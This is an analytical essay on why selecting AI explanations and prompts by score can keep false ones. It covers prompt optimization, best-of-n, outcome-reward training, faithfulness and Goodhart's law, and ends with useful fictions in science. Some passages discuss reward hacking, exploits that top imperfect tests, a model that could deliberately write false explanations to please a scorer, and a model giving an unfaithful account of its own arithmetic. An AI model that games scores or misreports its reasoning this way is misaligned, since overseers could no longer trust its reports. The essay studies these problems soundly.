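# When Explanations Are Selected for Usefulness Rather Than Truth

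## What it means to choose an explanation because it helps

Language models produce many explanations, such as the steps that lead to an answer or the rules of thumb that go into another model's instructions. The people who build and study these models often keep an explanation because it raises a score, and a false explanation can do that too. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic search for better instructions that ended with the rule that a certain kind of logic puzzle always has a definitive answer. The rule is false, since the correct answer is sometimes "unknown", but the model scored higher with it.

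One such case could be an accident. We can't tell whether choosing explanations for their usefulness routinely leaves people with false ones until we define what "useful" and "false" mean for a piece of text.

### Uplift

An explanation, in the broad sense that the question needs, is a text that someone offers as the reason why something is so, or as the reason for an answer. Rationales and rules of thumb both count. The recipient is the person or model that uses the text to do a task. The uplift is how much the text helps:

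U(e) = average score with e − average score without e

If a model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly unaided and 70 when given the explanation e, U(e) is 0.08. If it answers only 55 correctly with the explanation, U(e) is −0.07.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the same quantity for human decision-makers and call it the behavioral value of an explanation. They treat it as a treatment effect, the difference in average score between people randomly assigned to get the explanation and people who don't get it. They insist that researchers first define the task by listing the actions open to the recipient, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, and a rule that scores each action in each state. Without a task, there is no score from which to calculate uplift. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the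 same work, Jessica Hullman complains that many papers on explainable AI never define one.

Uplift depends on what a particular recipient was missing, so it is not a property of the text alone. A theorem in the paper by Guo and colleagues shows this with an ideal reasoner who sees every input that a predictive model saw, knows the model's prediction, and knows how inputs and outcomes are related. An explanation computed from those inputs and that prediction does not change the reasoner's expected score, because it only rearranges information the reasoner already has. People and real models do gain from such explanations, but only because they had failed to extract something from the information they had.

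In tests from three papers, the same prompt (the instruction text a model receives) helped one model and hurt another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 transfers in which a prompt tuned to one model on chess puzzles was given unchanged to another. The new model's average score rose in 31 transfers, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark on whether one passage of text supports another, a prompt tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on the model DeepSeek-V3 usually helped two other models as well, though generally by less, and in a few cases the tuned prompt did worse than the plain one it was meant to replace. The tasks and models differ too much to compare the averages across papers.

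Whether an explanation helps depends on the task as well as the recipient. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares how four models perform when the worked examples in their prompts come with and without explanations. Explanations written by the model o3-mini raised average accuracy from 0.587 to 0.814 on a test of spotting sarcasm, but lowered it from 0.724 to 0.608 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

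So "this explanation is useful" is short for a longer statement, which names who used it and on what.

### How explanations get selected

Selection is any process that uses a score to keep some candidate explanations and drop others. The unaided score is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by the score they produce gives the same order as ranking them by uplift, the improvement over the unaided score. A developer who ranks candidates this way is therefore selecting for uplift, even without measuring the unaided score.

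The simplest procedure, best of n, is to write n candidates, try each on the same questions, and keep the one that does best. The size of n matters. In one set of runs, Melcer and colleagues compared a search that adopted every new prompt automatically with searches that adopted a new prompt only if it beat the current one in a test. Testing one new prompt per round gave no detectable improvement over automatic adoption (p = 0.44), but testing five gave a clear one (p = 0.0014). They conclude that, at least in that setting, the benefit came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt and less from rejecting bad ones.

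Prompt optimization, the automatic search for the instruction text that gives a model the highest score on a task, usually does this in a loop. In the version that Melcer and colleagues studied, the model answers a few training questions under the current prompt. A language model then compares those answers with the correct ones and writes criticism, which another call uses to rewrite the prompt. The cycle repeats, often with a best-of-n round at the end of each pass. The loop scores the answers, but no step checks whether the sentences in the prompt are true.

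Developers also select explanations as training material. A strong model writes reasoning traces, the text that comes before its answer, for problems with known solutions. The developers discard the traces that end in a wrong answer and train another model on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes this as a standard stage in building recent reasoning models. The filter checks only the final answer, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number passes as easily as a clean one.

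Reinforcement learning builds the selection into the training itself. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on the steps. DeepSeek's recipe for its R1 model, as Cetin and colleagues describe it, comes close to this. The model writes a group of outputs for each question. A correct output in the right format gets 1, a wrong one in the right format gets −0.5, and one that breaks the format gets −1. The procedure then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four well-formatted outputs is correct, the average reward is −0.125, so the correct output ends up with about +1.7 and the other three with about −0.6 each. Training then makes outputs like the correct one more likely and outputs like the other three less likely. The +1.7 applies to the whole correct output, including any nonsensical steps.

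Here the model is the recipient of its own explanation, but only if it writes the trace first and then answers with the trace in view. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explain-then-predict, where the answer depends on the explanation, from predict-then-explain, where the model answers and then gives reasons. Reasons given after the answer cannot improve it, though they can still help someone else.

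Cetin and colleagues went further and made helpfulness to another model the reward. Their "teacher" model sees a problem with its solution and writes an explanation, and the reward rises with the probability that a "student" model then assigns to the correct solution. An explanation that simply repeats the solution would score very well but teach nothing, so they added a penalty for steps to which the student assigns low probability given only the question and the text so far. The copied solution shows that a text can be true and give large uplift without explaining anything.

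### Truth, validity, faithfulness, plausibility

People call an explanation "right" for at least four reasons. It is factually true if its claims about the world are correct. It is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer it accompanies. It is plausible if it seems right to a reader, whether or not it is.

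A helpful explanation can be false, as a simple addition problem shows. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimates the sum at around 92, while a parallel path looks up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it isn't what the model did. The researchers suggest that this mismatch arises because the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

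Suppose it had written, "The sum is near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95." This explanation would be roughly faithful but invalid as it stands, because "near 92" doesn't exclude 85 until someone specifies how near. A schoolteacher would probably mark it down.

An explanation can also be valid without being true, or true without being valid. Suppose a question wrongly states that Albert Einstein was born in 1889 and adds that he died at 76. The conclusion that he died in 1965 follows, but it is false, because he was born in 1879 and died in 1955. Conversely, "Einstein was a physicist, so he died in 1955" contains two true statements, but the second does not follow from the first. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), which also uses Einstein's dates, adds the notion of groundedness, which is agreement with the material supplied in the question. Groundedness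 is a weaker requirement than factual truth, since an explanation can agree perfectly with a document that is mistaken.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) require each step of a valid reasoning trace to be correct under the rules of its field and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. Where possible, they prefer a mechanical check, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, to someone's impression that the argument looks sound. They also note that a trace can show exactly what a model relied on and still be incorrect. For example, if a model misreads a 7 as a 1 and calculates with the 1, its trace can show this faithfully.

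The literature uses "faithfulness" in two ways. Lee and Hockenmaier report that it most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, and sometimes means accurate representation of the model's internal process. Only the second sense concerns where the answer came from. Reserving "faithfulness" for that sense lets "validity" cover much of the first. Faithfulness is also harder to measure than to define. When Dhaini and colleagues applied two automatic tests of it to the same explanations, the tests disagreed on about half of them. That disagreement is too large to ignore, though part of it may come from the choice of threshold, since one test counted only the top-scoring quarter as faithful.

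The choice between those two tests also affected uplift. On school-level maths problems, Dhaini and colleagues used one of the tests to select the explanations from each model that scored as most faithful. Selecting this way instead of at random raised accuracy by 0.371 for a large Llama model but lowered it by 0.405 for a small Mistral model. Explanations that score as more faithful are therefore not always more useful.

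*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an invented system that purports to explain each decision by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their own decisions improve. The highlights are useful, but none of them reveals what the system relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

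Guo and colleagues found something similar with real people when they reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from a model. Highlights meant to show which words had influenced the model raised participants' accuracy by 0.10. Random highlights, which carried no information about the model's reasons, still raised it by 0.07, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

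A plausible explanation can do harm when the reader needs a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, worse than one odd enough to make the judge suspicious.

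### Cases that strain the definitions

Much of what prompt optimization produces consists of commands, which can be good or bad to follow but are neither true nor false. One example is "Never accept 'unknown' prematurely", from the logic-puzzle prompt. The prompt also gives a reason for this command, that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", and the reason is false. Anyone who counts falsehoods in prompts first has to separate the commands from the reasons. A rough test is to put "it is true that" in front of a sentence and see whether the result makes sense. Even when the reason is false, the uplift may have come from the command alone.

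The word "always" raises a different difficulty. Suppose 95 of 100 puzzles have definite answers. The rule that these puzzles always have definite answers is false, but it is correct in 95 cases. A researcher could correctly record it as false or as 95% accurate, depending on whether they grade the rule or its applications. "Nearly all of these puzzles have definite answers" is true and carries almost the same information, but a recipient may act on it quite differently, so its uplift can differ too. Scientists state over-broad rules on purpose when they idealize, for example by ignoring friction.

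Some selected text has no meaning to assess. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, compared several ways of generating prompts and noted that the candidates from a reinforcement-learning method "appear scrambled and incoherent". Such a string might well raise a score, but it makes no claim that could be false, so counting it as false would overstate how much falsehood selection produces.

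An explanation can also consist of true statements that are not the reason for the answer. Dhaini and colleagues shuffled explanations within a dataset, so that each worked example carried the explanation for a different one. The sentences were as true as before, but they no longer explained the answer beside them. Average accuracy was 0.04 to 0.10 lower than with correctly matched explanations chosen by a faithfulness test, depending on who had written the explanations. On the sarcasm test, however, models given their own shuffled explanations did slightly better. Checking the sentences one at a time tests whether they are true, but not whether they give the reason for that particular answer.

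An explanation can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Siegel and colleagues work with a test in which the experimenter inserts a word into a question. If the model's answer changes and its explanation never mentions the word, the explanation has left out something that mattered, even if everything it says is accurate. But a model can pass this test every time by copying out the entire question as its explanation, which doesn't show which words affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that rewards an explanation for mentioning influential words more often than uninfluential ones.

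### Two versions of the question

After we exclude commands and gibberish, each remaining candidate is true or false in a stated sense, so we can state the question exactly. It has two versions that are easy to confuse.

On the stronger version, a false candidate explanation is more likely to be kept than a true one, so selection raises the share of explanations that are false.

On the weaker version, selection lets false explanations through without favouring them. If 80 of 100 candidates are false and a procedure keeps one in four without regard to truth, it keeps 20 false explanations and 5 true ones. Four-fifths of the survivors are false, the same share as at the start. Even a procedure that favours true explanations can leave a majority of false ones. If it keeps half of the true candidates and a quarter of the false ones, 10 true and 20 false explanations survive.

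How to reduce the number of false explanations depends on whether selection favours them or is unrelated to truth. If selection is unrelated to truth, the problem lies entirely in the supply of candidates, but if it favours falsehood, better candidates will only partly help, and keeping a smaller fraction of them can make the problem worse. Distinguishing the two cases requires counting the false explanations among those the procedure rejected as well as those it kept. A single false explanation that was kept, like the rule about logic puzzles, is consistent with either case.

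## Does choosing for usefulness favour false explanations?

The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A false explanation can be useful, and a true one can be useless.
2. Some of the candidates are false and useful.
3. The selection depends only on usefulness.
4. So nothing protects truth.

The premise that usefulness and truth can differ is hard to dispute. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the concept of representation in philosophy and several sciences, gives the example of an animal that sees predators where there are none. Suppose that the animal loses 1 unit of energy each time it flees and 100 each time it is attacked, and that 2 rustles in 100 come from a predator. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always flees loses 100 units and one that never flees loses 200, so the animal that takes every rustle for a predator is better off even though it is wrong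 98 times.

An agent with more information can also do worse at a task. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay*, imagine a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task of naming the left-hand digit. An agent that can tell only whether the state starts with 0 or 1 has one bit of information and is always right. Another agent recognises 01 and 11 but confuses 00 with 10. It has 1.5 bits on average and is right 75% of the time. Neither agent believes anything false, so this is a weaker point than the one about predators. It shows that a score depends on knowing the particular facts a task needs rather than on how much an agent knows overall.

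Selecting for usefulness can pick a false explanation only if the writer includes one among the candidates. The rule about logic puzzles shows that language models sometimes write false explanations.

The premise about selection fits best of n, prompt optimization and outcome rewards fairly well.

The premises establish that a false explanation can survive selection, but not that selection raises the share of false explanations. That conclusion needs a further premise about how truth and usefulness are related in the pool of candidates. A gardener's sieve sorts stones only by size, yet the stones it keeps are heavier on average than those that fall through, because big stones tend to be heavy. Similarly, selecting only for usefulness will also favour true explanations if they tend to be more useful. Philosophers of science disagree about how far success is a sign of truth, but we can calculate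 the effect of selection on different pools without settling that.

A similar argument about perception has run into the same difficulty. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes the "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem, which Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues proved in a model of evolution. In that model, animals that use their senses only to maximise their payoff drive to extinction those that use them to build an accurate model of the world. The paper replies that visual perception requires accurate internal models, so "fitness needs truth". Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, who review this debate, list factors that can change the outcome, such as the resources that information requires, changes in the environment, and whether one representation has to serve several tasks.

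### When most candidates are false

Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are true and 900 are false, and a developer tests how useful each one is. True explanations pass with probability 0.6 and false ones with probability 0.1, so on average 60 true and 90 false explanations pass. Sixty percent of those that pass are false, even though a true explanation was six times as likely to pass. These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples about correlation, exploits and rattling machines.

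Selection raised the share of true explanations from 10% to 40%, but the pool began with nine false candidates for every true one.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same arithmetic to science. Let R be the number of true hypotheses for each false one, 1 − β the probability that a true hypothesis passes the test, and α the probability that a false one does. Then

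share of true hypotheses among those that pass = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

With R = 1/9, 1 − β = 0.6 and α = 0.1, this gives 0.4, as in the example. Ioannidis imagines searching 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A variant that just passes the usual statistical test is about twelve times as likely to be a real cause as one picked at random, but that chance is still only about 0.12%.

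In a reply that reuses the title *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) argue that the model gives studies too little evidential weight to prove the title's claim. Their objection doesn't affect the formula's arithmetic, but it is a reason to measure the formula's three inputs before concluding that most selected explanations are false. A pass-or-fail count also ignores how easily a candidate passed, which may help show whether it is true.

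A second test can remove most of the false explanations. Suppose the developer tests the 150 survivors with different questions and a different recipient, and the pass rates stay the same. If passing the first test doesn't make a false explanation more likely to pass the second, 36 true and 9 false explanations remain, so 80% are true. A third test leaves about 22 true ones and 1 false one, but by then the developer has discarded nearly four-fifths of the true explanations.

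Extra tests do harm if a candidate needs to pass only one of them. If each of the original candidates gets five tries, about 99 true and 369 false ones pass at least once, so only 21% of the survivors are true. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) calculates how much it helps to require more than one positive result in scientific studies. Suppose there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, and studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. About 20% of the hypotheses with at least one positive result in ten studies are then true, compared with 90% of those with at least three.

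Developers sometimes follow the laxer policy without meaning to. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies systems that keep generating solutions until one passes an imperfect check, such as a set of software tests. Wrong solutions sometimes pass too, and more sampling can't separate them from the right ones. The paper finds that the best number of attempts is low.

The benefit of a second test also depends on its errors being independent of the first one's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) had language models judge proposed answers to maths problems, and compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. The majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers instead of 93.1%, but it also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers instead of 50.7%, which is twice as large an increase in proportion. The accuracy of the accepted answers, calculated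 for each problem and then averaged, hardly changed. If most judges would accept a wrong answer, a majority vote among more of them is more likely to accept it. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about science. It finds that replication can gradually separate true hypotheses from false ones, but that whatever makes the original studies unreliable also affects the replications.

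### When truth and usefulness are loosely correlated

Explanations can also be more or less true, in the sense that they describe the facts more or less accurately. Suppose that truth and usefulness are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average truth of candidates rises or falls in a straight line with their usefulness. The correlation r says how closely the two go together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. If a developer picks the most useful of n candidates,

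expected truth of the winner = r × E(n)

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, and truth is in standard deviations above the average candidate. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives the general version of this formula and credits it to David and Galambos.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives E(100) as about 2.51. With r = 0.3, the most useful of 100 candidates is therefore expected to be 0.75 standard deviations truer than average. A developer who could rank the candidates by truth would get 2.51. Choosing by usefulness loses most of that gain, but it still does better than picking at random. As long as r is positive, a larger n never lowers the expected truth of the chosen candidate.

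That is an average over many selections. With these numbers, about one winner in five is still less true than the average candidate. By the same formula, if r is −0.3, picking the most useful of 100 candidates lowers expected truth by 0.75 standard deviations.

The shortfall between 0.75 and 2.51 is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

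It is also fairly harmless. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post that Manheim and Garrabrant expand on, points out that if this is the only problem, the candidate with the highest measured value is still the best one to choose. Expecting it to be as true as it is useful would be a mistake. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of problem the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example, the correction multiplies the winner's usefulness by 0.3.

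This mild case can mislead a researcher who looks only at the explanations that were kept. The correlation in the whole pool is 0.3, but among the most useful 1% it is only about 0.1, because those candidates differ so little in usefulness. The researcher might conclude that the score has almost nothing to do with truth, even though selecting by it has already achieved most of the sorting it can. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that with normal distributions, the correlation among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but the goal keeps rising, provided that it varies more than the error in the measure. They call this the benign Goodhart's law.

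### When the highest scores belong to falsehoods

Now suppose that 99% of the candidates are true, and that the other 1% are false but score above every true one. A rule like "the answer is always C" could do this on a test whose author had put nearly all the right answers under C. Such candidates are called exploits because they score well through a flaw in the test. An exploit is selected whenever the pool contains at least one, and for a pool of n candidates the chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

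| Number of candidates | Expected truth of the winner if r = 0.3 (standard deviations above average) | Chance that the winner is false if 1% are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | nearly 100% |

If usefulness and truth both follow bell curves and are loosely correlated, choosing the most useful explanation from a larger set of candidates tends to produce a truer one. But selection favours falsehood in the strong sense when a few false explanations score higher on usefulness than any true one, because a larger search is more likely to find and choose one of them, even if nearly every candidate is true.

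Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as extremal Goodhart, because the measure takes an extreme value only where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind. In the example, a developer who read 50 randomly chosen candidates would still have a 61% chance of finding no exploits.

In a real pool, selection may improve quality at first but reduce it as the pool grows. Wahi (2026) constructs a toy model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* with five possible outputs, whose average quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two highest-scoring outputs are poor but rare, making up 3.5% and 0.5% of what the model writes. Picking the top scorer of eight raises the expected quality to about 0.68, because eight draws usually include a good output and often miss both of these poor ones.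 With 100 draws, the expected quality is about 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection, and with thousands it approaches 0.10, the quality of the rarest output.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best of n, which picks the highest-scoring of n candidates. They prove that, given a few technical assumptions, expected true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Heavy selection on an imperfect score is therefore not necessarily harmful. The simplest reason, given by Wahi, is that a score can be too high by the same amount for every candidate and still rank them correctly. The measured score rises in all four patterns, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

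Selecting for usefulness can fail to favour true explanations even if exploits don't form a separate class. An explanation's score has one part that reflects its truth and one that doesn't. If both parts follow bell curves, a very high score usually means that both are fairly high. If the second part has a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, a very high score almost always comes from that part alone. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the two parts are independent and the truth part has a sufficiently lighter tail, then in the limit of extreme scores, an explanation's expected truth falls back to the pool average, so selection has not improved it.

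El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that heavy tails can even make the correlation between measure and goal negative among the top scorers. They suggest a rough limit on how strict selection should be when the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. With an overall correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any test of usefulness is likely to track truth that closely, so if power-law errors turn out to be common in prompt search, picking the single best of hundreds of candidates would be hard to defend.

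The selected candidates can also be less true than the pool's average if the worst candidates have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which low values of the goal tend to come with huge errors in the measure, so stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum. The 1% of exploits follow the same pattern, since only false candidates get undeserved points.

One remedy is to avoid always taking the top scorer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that the larger the pool of candidates, the more often the winner's score was an overestimate. Drawing the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores, gave only a modest improvement. If the odds are too even, the draw ignores real information in the scores.

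### When the truth is hard to use

In the examples so far, false explanations win through luck or a flaw in the test. They can also win a fair test, because some recipients can't make good use of the truth.

Suppose a factory has 100 machines, of which 30 are faulty. Of the faulty machines, 27 rattle, and so do 5 of the 70 without faults. The rule "a machine is faulty exactly when it rattles" is false, because 3 faulty machines don't rattle and 5 machines without faults do. But a worker who follows it classifies the other 92 machines correctly.

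The true explanation of how to find a fault is a five-step test. An expert who uses it diagnoses 98 of 100 machines correctly. A novice diagnoses only 85 correctly, because small slips add up. Someone who gets each step right 97% of the time gets all five right only about 86% of the time. Either of them would get 92 right with the false rule, so a manager who compares the two explanations on novices will keep the false rule, and one who compares them on experts will keep the true test.

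Better measurement wouldn't help the novices' manager find the true explanation. If the false rule had won by luck, a trial on 10,000 machines would probably expose it. But the false rule is more useful to novices in this factory, and a larger trial would only confirm that. Repeating this kind of trial removes many false explanations from a mixed pool, but here it would remove the true one.

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues show that if one representation keeps every distinction that another makes and adds some of its own, the best score an agent can get with it is never lower, as long as the extra detail doesn't make it harder to use. An ideal worker who knew both the five-step test and whether the machine rattled would never do worse than with the rattle alone. That condition fails for the novice, who does worse because they make mistakes carrying out the steps.

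The false rule's accuracy also depends on where the worker uses it. Suppose a second factory also has 30 faulty machines, but only 15 of them rattle. The rule now gets 80 machines right, 15 faulty and 65 sound. If the five-step test doesn't rely on rattling, novices using it still get 85 right, so the explanation that did worse in the first factory now does better. This is a distribution shift, which means that people use the explanation on different cases from those used to select it.

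The four-state world gives a similar result when the tasks vary. The one-bit agent that always named the left-hand digit correctly can only guess the right-hand digit and whether the two digits differ. Using the best strategy for each of these three tasks, it is right 67% of the time on average. The 1.5-bit agent, which did worse on the original task, averages 83%.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which the relationship between a measure and a goal collapses under optimization. The first factory has no such collapse, because novices' scores point away from the truth from the start. The second factory is closer to what they call a change in regime, a form of extremal Goodhart, although someone carried the rule into the new regime rather than selection pushing it to an extreme.

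Sometimes there is a true alternative to the false rule that is simpler than the difficult test. "Treat a machine as faulty if it rattles; in this factory that is right about 92% of the time" is true, and a novice who follows it will classify machines exactly as the false rule would, so the two versions get the same score. If both are in the pool, their scores give no reason to keep the false one. If only the false one is in the pool, it is false because of how the writer worded it, and it was selected for the useful advice it contains.

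### When the candidates change in response to the score

Selecting from a fixed pool of explanations can do only limited damage, because it adds no new ones. Prompt optimization rewrites its candidates based on their scores, and reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. Both can therefore lead to Manheim and Garrabrant's causal kind of Goodhart's law, in which someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal.

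*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model trained to predict how good people will find an answer may start to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with explanations. If careful writers produce explanations that are both detailed and true, detail is a fair sign of truth until an optimization loop starts adding detail to raise the score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* observes that this kind of failure disappears when one only picks among existing candidates, so choosing the best of n from a fixed pool avoids it. Wahi mentions a case where a revised prompt raised a judge's approval of a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying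 defects didn't change.

Rewriting and training can also make exploits more common. If training on high-scoring explanations raises the share of exploits from 1% to 10%, the chance that the best of ten candidates is an exploit rises from 10% to 65%, about the same as for the best of a hundred before training.

A model can produce false explanations without anyone intending it to. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the word "adversarial" for cases where another agent has goals of its own. Their example is the story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A model that deliberately wrote false explanations to please a scorer would be adversarial in this sense. A model that training had merely pushed towards whatever scored well would not be, even if it produced the same explanations. A developer who looked only at the scores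 couldn't tell the two apart.

### The condition for selection to work against truth

If selection keeps a fraction t of the true explanations in a fixed pool and a fraction f of the false ones, it multiplies the ratio of false to true explanations by f/t. It therefore favours false explanations exactly when f is greater than t.

The original argument lacks this premise, which can be true for several reasons. Recipients may handle a simple falsehood better than a complicated truth, as the novices did. The cutoff may be so high that mostly exploits reach it. The test may cover too narrow a range of cases to include those where a false rule fails. When the candidates change in response to the score, the writer can produce more falsehoods from one round to the next even if f stays below t in every round.

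Even within one pool, f/t can also change with how many candidates the developer keeps. Suppose that 90 of the 900 false candidates in the pool of 1,000 pass, and that 10 of those 90 are exploits that outscore everything else. If the developer keeps all 150 candidates that pass, the share of true explanations rises from 10% to 40%. If the developer keeps only the ten with the highest scores, it falls to zero.

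## Useful fictions in science

A developer who learns that a selected explanation is false may still want to keep it. Scientists often make the same choice. Astronomers calculate a planet's path as if all its mass sat at one point, and chemists calculate the pressure of a gas as if its molecules took up no room. Philosophers and economists have argued for more than a century about what makes such falsehoods acceptable. We can use their answers to judge a falsehood that someone kept only because it raised a score.

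### Fictions and hypotheses

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger wrote one of the earliest systematic defences of useful fictions, *The Philosophy of "As If"*. He drafted its main theory in the 1870s but published it only in 1911. Podnieks (2021), in *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s*, reconstructs the theory from long quotations. The theory rests on a distinction between hypotheses, which people hope to find true, and fictions, which they know are false and justify by their usefulness.

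Vaihinger's example of a hypothesis is that humans are descended from lower mammals. It implies that an observer alive at the time would have seen our ancestors, and that we may still find their remains. His example of a fiction is Goethe's idea of an animal archetype, of which every known species is a modification. Handy (1967) explains in *Vaihinger, Hans (1852–1933)* that Goethe never believed the archetype had existed. He treated animals as if they were variations on it, which suggested a new way to classify them and later helped Darwin.

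According to Handy, Vaihinger's rule is to choose the most probable hypothesis but the most expedient fiction. A single contrary fact can refute a hypothesis but not a fiction, because nobody claimed that the fiction was true. A developer who ranks explanations by uplift therefore applies the test for fictions to all of them, including those that readers will take for hypotheses.

Some of Vaihinger's fictions depart from reality without contradicting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* gives the example of treating a planet's mass as if it were all at one point. The calculation comes out nearly right because the neglected features have little influence on the orbit. Vaihinger thought other fictions were self-contradictory. His favourite example was the atom, which he took to be a point without size that adds up to matter with size. He saw too many contradictions.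 Einstein wrote to him in 1919 that the concept of a point is consistent within its own system, and Podnieks agrees. Physicists have since established that atoms exist, though not the sizeless kind that Vaihinger had in mind.

His observation that people come to forget that fictions are fictions has held up better. According to Vaihinger, Adam Smith deliberately built an artificial economic system in which people act only from self-interest. Smith's followers took this for a hypothesis and then for a dogma, until some believed that people have to act selfishly. Vaihinger thought that recognising an idea as a fiction takes a highly trained mind. Handy adds that even the first users of a fiction have often mistaken it for a hypothesis.

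Vaihinger denied that an idea's usefulness shows it to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main difference between him and pragmatists such as William James. Yet he also wrote that what we call true is only what remains after selection has removed the ideas that don't serve us. Podnieks reconciles these positions by limiting the second to ideas about what lies beyond our sensations. For claims we can check directly against experience, Vaihinger kept something close to the ordinary notion of truth.

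### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman extended the defence to whole theories. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argues that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, and not count unrealistic assumptions as a separate fault. He even holds that an important theory must have descriptively false assumptions, because explaining a lot with a little requires leaving nearly everything out.

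His first example is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance in feet, t the time in seconds and g about 32. Physicists derive it for a vacuum. It predicts that a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof will land after 2 seconds, and a real ball takes very nearly that long, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. The formula is far off for a feather, and it also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. It predicts that the ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and will then be moving at 800 feet per second and still speeding up. A real ball takes noticeably longer and reaches its top speed well before it hits the ground.

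The formula does worse at 30,000 feet than at sea level, even though the thinner air there is closer to the vacuum that the formula supposedly assumes. So nobody could decide when to use the formula by measuring how far the assumption is from the truth. Friedman concludes that someone has to find out where the formula works and how large its errors are, and that this information is an essential part of the hypothesis. This demanding requirement is easy to overlook beside the more provocative claim about false assumptions.

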